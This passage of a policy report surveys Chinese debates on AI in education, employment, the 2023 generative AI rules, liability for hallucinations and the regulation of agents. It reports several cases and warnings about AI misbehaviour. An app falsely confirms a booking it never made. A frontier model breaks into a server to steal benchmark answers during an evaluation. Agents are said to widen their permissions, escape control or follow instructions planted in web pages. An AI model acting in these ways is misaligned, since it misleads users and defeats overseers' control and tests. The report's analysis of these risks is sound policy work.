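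The two lecturers disagree about which skill the paper is meant to teach. If students need to learn to summarise, AI does the exercise for them, and the old assignment is worth defending. If they need to learn to ask a good question about rural schools, a machine's summary may give them more time to practise. Zhou Feng's argument suggests that beginners can't neatly separate the two skills, because they learn what a good question looks like by writing summaries.

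### The teacher's job

Few of these writers expected teachers to disappear. Zou Hongjun (邹红军) of Central China Normal University argued that AI can't take ethical responsibility for a child and has no love for its pupils. Zou also argued that algorithms are finite, so AI can offer only a finite number of teaching plans, while a teacher can devise infinitely many. This argument is weak, because no teacher needs infinitely many plans and the AI's plans could easily be better than the teacher's.

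Lu Daokun (陆道坤) of Jiangsu University expected classrooms to have a human teacher, a machine teacher and students. The machine would do much of the repetitive work, while the human planned each pupil's development and handled emotional and moral education. But Lu also wrote that teachers were already overloaded and so had little time to think about new technology. Both versions of the course paper would take teachers more time at first, either to check drafts or to arrange school visits.

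### Learning and junior work

The claims about learning are less settled than those about hiring. Shao's pupil and the newspaper's reports on software for screening theses confirm that copying became a practical problem, as many people predicted in 2023, but they don't show that AI has weakened independent thought in general. Han's trial doesn't show this either, because it assessed what ChatGPT could contribute to a paper, not what the students had learned. A fair test would have some classes study with AI and others without it, then examine all of them some weeks later without AI. It would also need to compare AI that gives finished answers with AI that tutors step by step, because Zhou Feng's objection applies mainly to finished answers.

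Employers face a similar problem, because junior staff learn a profession partly by doing its routine work. He and Li found a stronger effect on vacancies that require no experience. *当AI越来越聪明* ("As AI gets smarter"), by Yang Yanqing, Chen Haowen and Jiang Rui (2026) of ShanghaiTech University, uses an economic model in which workers differ in knowledge and AI can either do routine production or advise people. In the model, autonomous AI puts pressure on entry-level jobs while it is only good enough for ordinary production tasks, and wage inequality may grow. Once it can give expert advice, beginners can benefit too, and inequality grows more slowly.

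In the same model, AI that can't work autonomously is better for people with less knowledge, but total output is lower than with autonomous AI. This result is theoretical, and the real size of the trade-off is unknown. It suggests that following Economic Daily's advice to choose technology that assists workers could reduce output, and a company deciding on its own has little reason to accept that loss for the sake of people it hasn't hired yet.

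## The 2023 Interim Measures and the debate over regulation

China's first rules written specifically for generative AI mainly govern what chatbots may generate and what companies must do when the output breaks the law. They don't deal with jobs. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published a 21-article draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May, as Cao reported in *China invites public opinion on generative AI draft regulation* (2023). It approved the rules on 23 May, less than two weeks after comments closed. On 13 July, the regulator and six other government bodies, including the ministries of education and public security, issued the final text, *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), which took effect on 15 August.

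### What providers must do

The Interim Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video and similar content for the public in mainland China. Article 4 first requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids them to generate content that incites people to subvert state power, damages the country's image or stirs up separatism. It also bans pornography, ethnic hatred and "false and harmful information".

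The rules are stricter about politics than about accuracy. They ban the listed political content outright but only require providers to take "effective measures" to make answers more accurate and reliable. A provider whose chatbot invents a Tang poem probably breaks no rule if it has tried reasonably hard to prevent such errors.

The Interim Measures use similar wording for training data. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and get consent to use personal information unless the law allows otherwise. They must also take effective measures to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. Providers that use human labellers must write clear instructions for them, train them and check samples of their work.

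Providers are legally responsible as producers of online content. When they find illegal content, they must stop the model from generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. They must also report users who use the service to break the law and act against them, for instance by warning them or cutting off their access.

A service with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation" needs a security assessment, and its provider must file the algorithm with the regulator (算法备案). The phrase is vague. A chatbot that answers millions of people's questions about current affairs would clearly qualify, but a program that only retouches photographs might not. Inspectors can ask any provider where its training data came from and how its algorithm works.

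Penalties come from existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information. Where these laws set no penalty, officials can warn or publicly criticise a provider and order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

### What changed from the draft

The law firm Han Kun (2023) compared the two versions line by line in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比*. The main differences are these:

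| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if nobody offers the service to the public in China |
| Accuracy | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee its quality | Providers take effective measures to improve its quality |
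| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Before any public launch | Only for services that could sway or mobilise the public |
| Retraining after illegal output | Within three months | No deadline |
| Penalties where other laws have none | Suspension or closure, plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, with no fine |

The final text also introduced "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) regulation, the official term for giving a new technology room to develop while supervising its risks. In *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, published the day the text appeared, Jia and Wang (2023) described the text as far more supportive than expected.

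They were right about the technical duties, but the political ones barely changed. The final text even adds damage to the country's image to the list of banned content. It also drops the fine, but this is a smaller concession than it looks because regulators can still fine a provider under other laws. The accounting firm PwC (2023), in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*, interprets the change as a preference for correcting providers before punishing them, which seems fair.

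### One model in two places

Suppose a company trains a language model and offers it as a chatbot that anyone in China can use, while a university runs a copy on its own servers that only staff can use to search old committee papers. Either system could make up the same regulation.

The company offers a service to the public, so the Measures apply. It needs an agreement with registered users, a complaints channel and precautions against children becoming dependent on the chatbot. It probably also needs a security assessment and a filing. Article 2 exempts the university, along with any company or research institute that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The university must still obey personal data laws.

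The Han Kun lawyers Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin (2023) write in *平衡与发展* that the exemption greatly lightens the burden on research and reassures companies that want to use AI internally. The boundary is less clear than the example suggests, because the Measures don't define "the public". The university would presumably lose the exemption if it put the assistant on its admissions page for any applicant to use, but it is harder to say whether its forty thousand enrolled students count as "the public".

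The test is therefore who can use the system rather than how much harm it can do. That makes sense if the main fear is a chatbot influencing millions of people, but less sense for errors that feed into decisions, since a single administrator could reject an applicant because of a regulation the system made up.

### The debate in the newspaper and on its website

We found no signed Guangming Daily article from 2023 on the draft or final rules, or from 2025 on regulating AI. Scholars did comment elsewhere at the time. In Gong's *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance* (2023), written for Science and Technology Daily, Yin Ximing of the Beijing Institute of Technology says that a filing system doesn't restrict innovation as long as companies keep to principles of trust and safety. Whether this is true depends on how readily the regulator accepts filings, and Yin gives no refusal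 rates or waiting times.

Of the newspaper's 2026 articles, Jiang Yong's warning against value hegemony comes closest to asking for firm duties. Jiang wants people to make the final decision whenever algorithms are used in trials, medical diagnosis or resource allocation. Jiang also thinks ethical principles have little effect until institutions turn them into rules that can be checked and enforced.

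In *智能体嵌入公共治理的责任重构* (2026), Shi Jie (时杰) of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences describes why it is hard to keep a person in charge when government offices use AI. If officials accept the machine's conclusions unchecked, the decision is effectively automated, but if they recheck everything, the machine saves little work. Shi would therefore simplify the rules for tasks such as looking up information and require a human decision only where an error could affect someone's health or legal entitlements.

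Shi's article, like most of the detailed arguments about domestic law, is a Guangming Online repost, and it comes from the Chinese Social Sciences newspaper. Yang Jianjun (杨建军) of Northwest University of Political Science and Law puts industry first in *立法如何促进人工智能创新发展* (2026), another repost from that newspaper. Yang recommends "weak regulation, strong promotion" (弱规制、强促进), with a law that draws a few red lines, keeps barriers low and actively supports AI companies. Yang cites international competition and China's shortages of top researchers, basic algorithms and computing power. But light regulation wouldn't by itself produce more chips or researchers. Active support would have to do that, and a government can fund computing centres under strict rules too.

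Legal Daily's *利用人工智能实施刑事犯罪案件时有发生* (2026), also reposted, presents a case for firmer duties. Chen Jingchun (陈京春), who heads a criminal law school in Xi'an, argues that developers and deployers could face prosecution if neglecting their duties of care has serious consequences. Chen Wei (陈伟) of Southwest University of Political Science and Law says courts struggle to establish intent or causation when nobody can fully predict what a system will do. The convictions in the article are more conventional. A man in Huangshi, for instance, went to prison for helping fraudsters who imitated a grandson's voice to cheat old people out of 60,000 yuan. Existing law could deal with that case because there was a human criminal to convict.

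Shen Weixing (申卫星), a law professor at Tsinghua University, wants a comprehensive AI law soon. In *为人工智能发展系好法治“安全带”* (2026), which Guangming Online reposted in August, Shen compares such a law to a seat belt. Shen argues that clear rules can speed up AI development because companies, investors and customers hesitate when they don't know what is legal. Shen's evidence is that China's digital economy stayed among the world's largest after the country passed its cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. This shows that the laws didn't ruin the digital economy, but not that it would have grown more slowly without them.

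A research group in a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences project drafted a model for a comprehensive AI law in August 2023, the same year as the Measures. It is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023). Zhi Zhenfeng (支振锋), a law researcher at the same academy, would rather wait. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026), Zhi argues that AI's uses differ so much that one law covering all of them could end up as a set of empty principles. Zhi would write rules for particular fields first and unify them later. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 calls for faster work on a comprehensive law, while the plan of the legislature's standing committee only schedules research and drafting, with a review if circumstances allow.

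Shen thinks the moment is right because the technology has taken a fairly clear shape and the industry hasn't yet settled into a fixed form. The point about the industry is plausible, but the one about the technology is doubtful, because chatbots were already giving way to agents.

### Benefits and costs

The scholars disagree about whether duties on providers prevent harm at a cost developers can bear, and they offer little evidence on either part. Shen writes that generative AI had more than 600 million users in China by the end of 2025. Tang Zhiyu (汤枝玉, 2025), in a local commentary, puts the figure at 230 million in June 2024. The Measures evidently didn't stop the industry from growing. But large companies can afford lawyers and testers, so the number of users would be much the same even if many small developers had given up. A count of filed services would also leave out everyone who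 never applied.

The enforcement figures are also hard to use. The removals in the regulator's 2026 campaign don't show how many harmful answers providers' precautions prevented, and the Ministry of Public Security's rumour cases were against people who spread stories, not providers. A better test would compare a model's answers before and after its security assessment and record what the assessment cost companies of different sizes.

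### Responsibility for hallucinations

New labelling rules for AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. Four agencies, including the internet regulator, issued them, and a mandatory national standard sets out how to mark text, images, audio and video. As Tang explains, the rules forbid maliciously removing, altering, forging or hiding the labels, or supplying tools for doing so. Labels should help with fake videos but do much less about hallucinations, because chatbot users already know that a machine wrote the text, and the label doesn't show which sentences are false.

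On 18 May 2026, a customer in Zhenjiang, in eastern China, asked an AI app to book a restaurant table. The app confirmed the reservation, although it had no way to contact the restaurant. Legal Daily interviewed two professors at China University of Political Science and Law, Tao Qian (陶乾) and Zhang Linghan (张凌寒), about the case in *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导* (2026). Guangming Online reposted the interview on 29 June.

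Tao begins with China's Civil Code, reasoning that an AI platform supplies a service rather than a product, so strict liability for defective products doesn't apply and the platform is liable only if it was at fault. Fault means neglecting a legal duty or failing to take reasonable care. Tao wants these duties to be "inclusive and prudent", because heavy compliance costs could hold back the industry. Tao would also give model developers different duties from companies that run services.

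Zhang would also give companies "safe harbours" that shield them from liability if they take set precautions. But in Zhang's view, a platform can't escape responsibility just by calling an error a hallucination. It should be held responsible for the harm if it was careless or encouraged people to rely unreasonably on the system.

By either standard, the restaurant case looks bad for the platform. Its designers knew, or should have known, that the app couldn't make bookings. The problem also seems to have been fixable, since the app refused the same request when the reporter tried it later. In another case from the interview, a chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university's campuses and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was mistaken. The user sued the developer. The wrong information is harder to prevent than the promise, because nobody can list in advance every fact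 that a model might get wrong.

Li Aijun (李爱君) argued in *新规出台，如何推动生成式人工智能发展向上向善* (2023), published by Huanqiu, that the Measures already contained something like a safe harbour, because Article 14, on stopping, removing and reporting illegal content, in effect protects providers who comply. This is a generous reading, as Article 14 imposes those duties without promising immunity.

### From harmful content to agents

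An AI agent can delete a file or spend money before anyone has read its output, whereas the restaurant app only claimed to have acted. In *“数字同事”上岗，这事怎么看？* (2026), Guangming Online reporter Zhan Zhao (战钊) describes office agents that directly edit a company's original documents, and asks who should check the changes and answer for mistakes.

The internet regulator was making a similar shift. On 1 September 2026 its official Wang Lihong (王丽宏) listed five risks, in a CCTV News report that Guangming Online reposted:

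- AI systems are hard to explain and can fail after tiny changes in their input.
- Powerful models make cyberattacks easier and may escape control.
- Agents with broad permissions can do damage themselves or become tools for attackers.
- People misuse AI, for instance to produce illegal content or dangerous biological research.
- Some countries use export controls and their advantage in training data to dominate others.

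Wang says the danger is moving from AI generating harmful content to AI acting autonomously. Harmful content, the main subject of the 2023 rules, is now only part of Wang's fourth risk. The political concern remains in the fifth, where Wang accuses some countries of spreading their values through training data.

In November, Fang Binxing proposed four limits on AI autonomy, according to Song Yajuan's report for Guangming Online. An AI may make plans, improve itself, and use resources and tools, but it may not rewrite its ultimate goals, approve its own upgrades, set up a self-expanding cycle of acquiring resources, or widen its own permissions. Fang doesn't think an AI needs consciousness to be dangerous, because a system that gives its goal more weight than its constraints may treat human intervention as an obstacle.

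Fang blames reinforcement learning, which rewards results, and contrasts it with older training that kept models to a proper process. The contrast is slightly oversimplified, since developers also used reinforcement learning on the chatbots of 2023. The four limits also differ in how easily anyone could enforce them. An operating system can block an agent's access to a folder, but there is no file where an inspector can read a model's ultimate goals.

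Official rules on agents are still fairly soft. In May 2026 the internet regulator and two other bodies issued guidance calling for clear limits on what agents may decide and traceable records of what they do. In September a new version of the national AI safety framework listed the risks of agents separately. Wen Yuheng (文禹衡), a legal scholar interviewed in the reposted CCTV piece *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), says the framework isn't binding but regulators can use it to judge companies.

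Zhao Jingwu (赵精武) of Beihang University doubts that providers can meet every cybersecurity duty alone. In *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026), a Legal Daily article that Guangming Online reposted on 4 December, Zhao points out that users carelessly grant agents permissions or break their built-in restrictions, and that outsiders plant malicious instructions in web pages that agents read. This is a good reason to give users and third parties duties as well. But providers could also use it as an excuse, even though they choose the default permissions and can usually make a dangerous setting harder to switch on. Zhao also reports that a new national plan would improve the filing system for generative AI and extend it to agents.

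Xue Lan (薛澜) of Tsinghua University discusses international regulation in *推动全球人工智能治理制度构建* (2026), a signed article published in Guangming Daily on 15 October. Xue describes how a foreign frontier model broke into an open-source platform's server in July and stole the answers to a benchmark test. Xue wants countries to recognise one another's safety evaluations and to leave the most sensitive questions to talks between the major powers. Xue observes that the main countries' safety institutes are divided along political lines, which makes even technical cooperation difficult.

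Wang said that recent incidents of this kind had happened during safety evaluations. The Interim Measures would exempt a Chinese developer testing a model that it hasn't yet offered to the public. Extending the filing system to agents would not close this gap if only services open to the public had to file.
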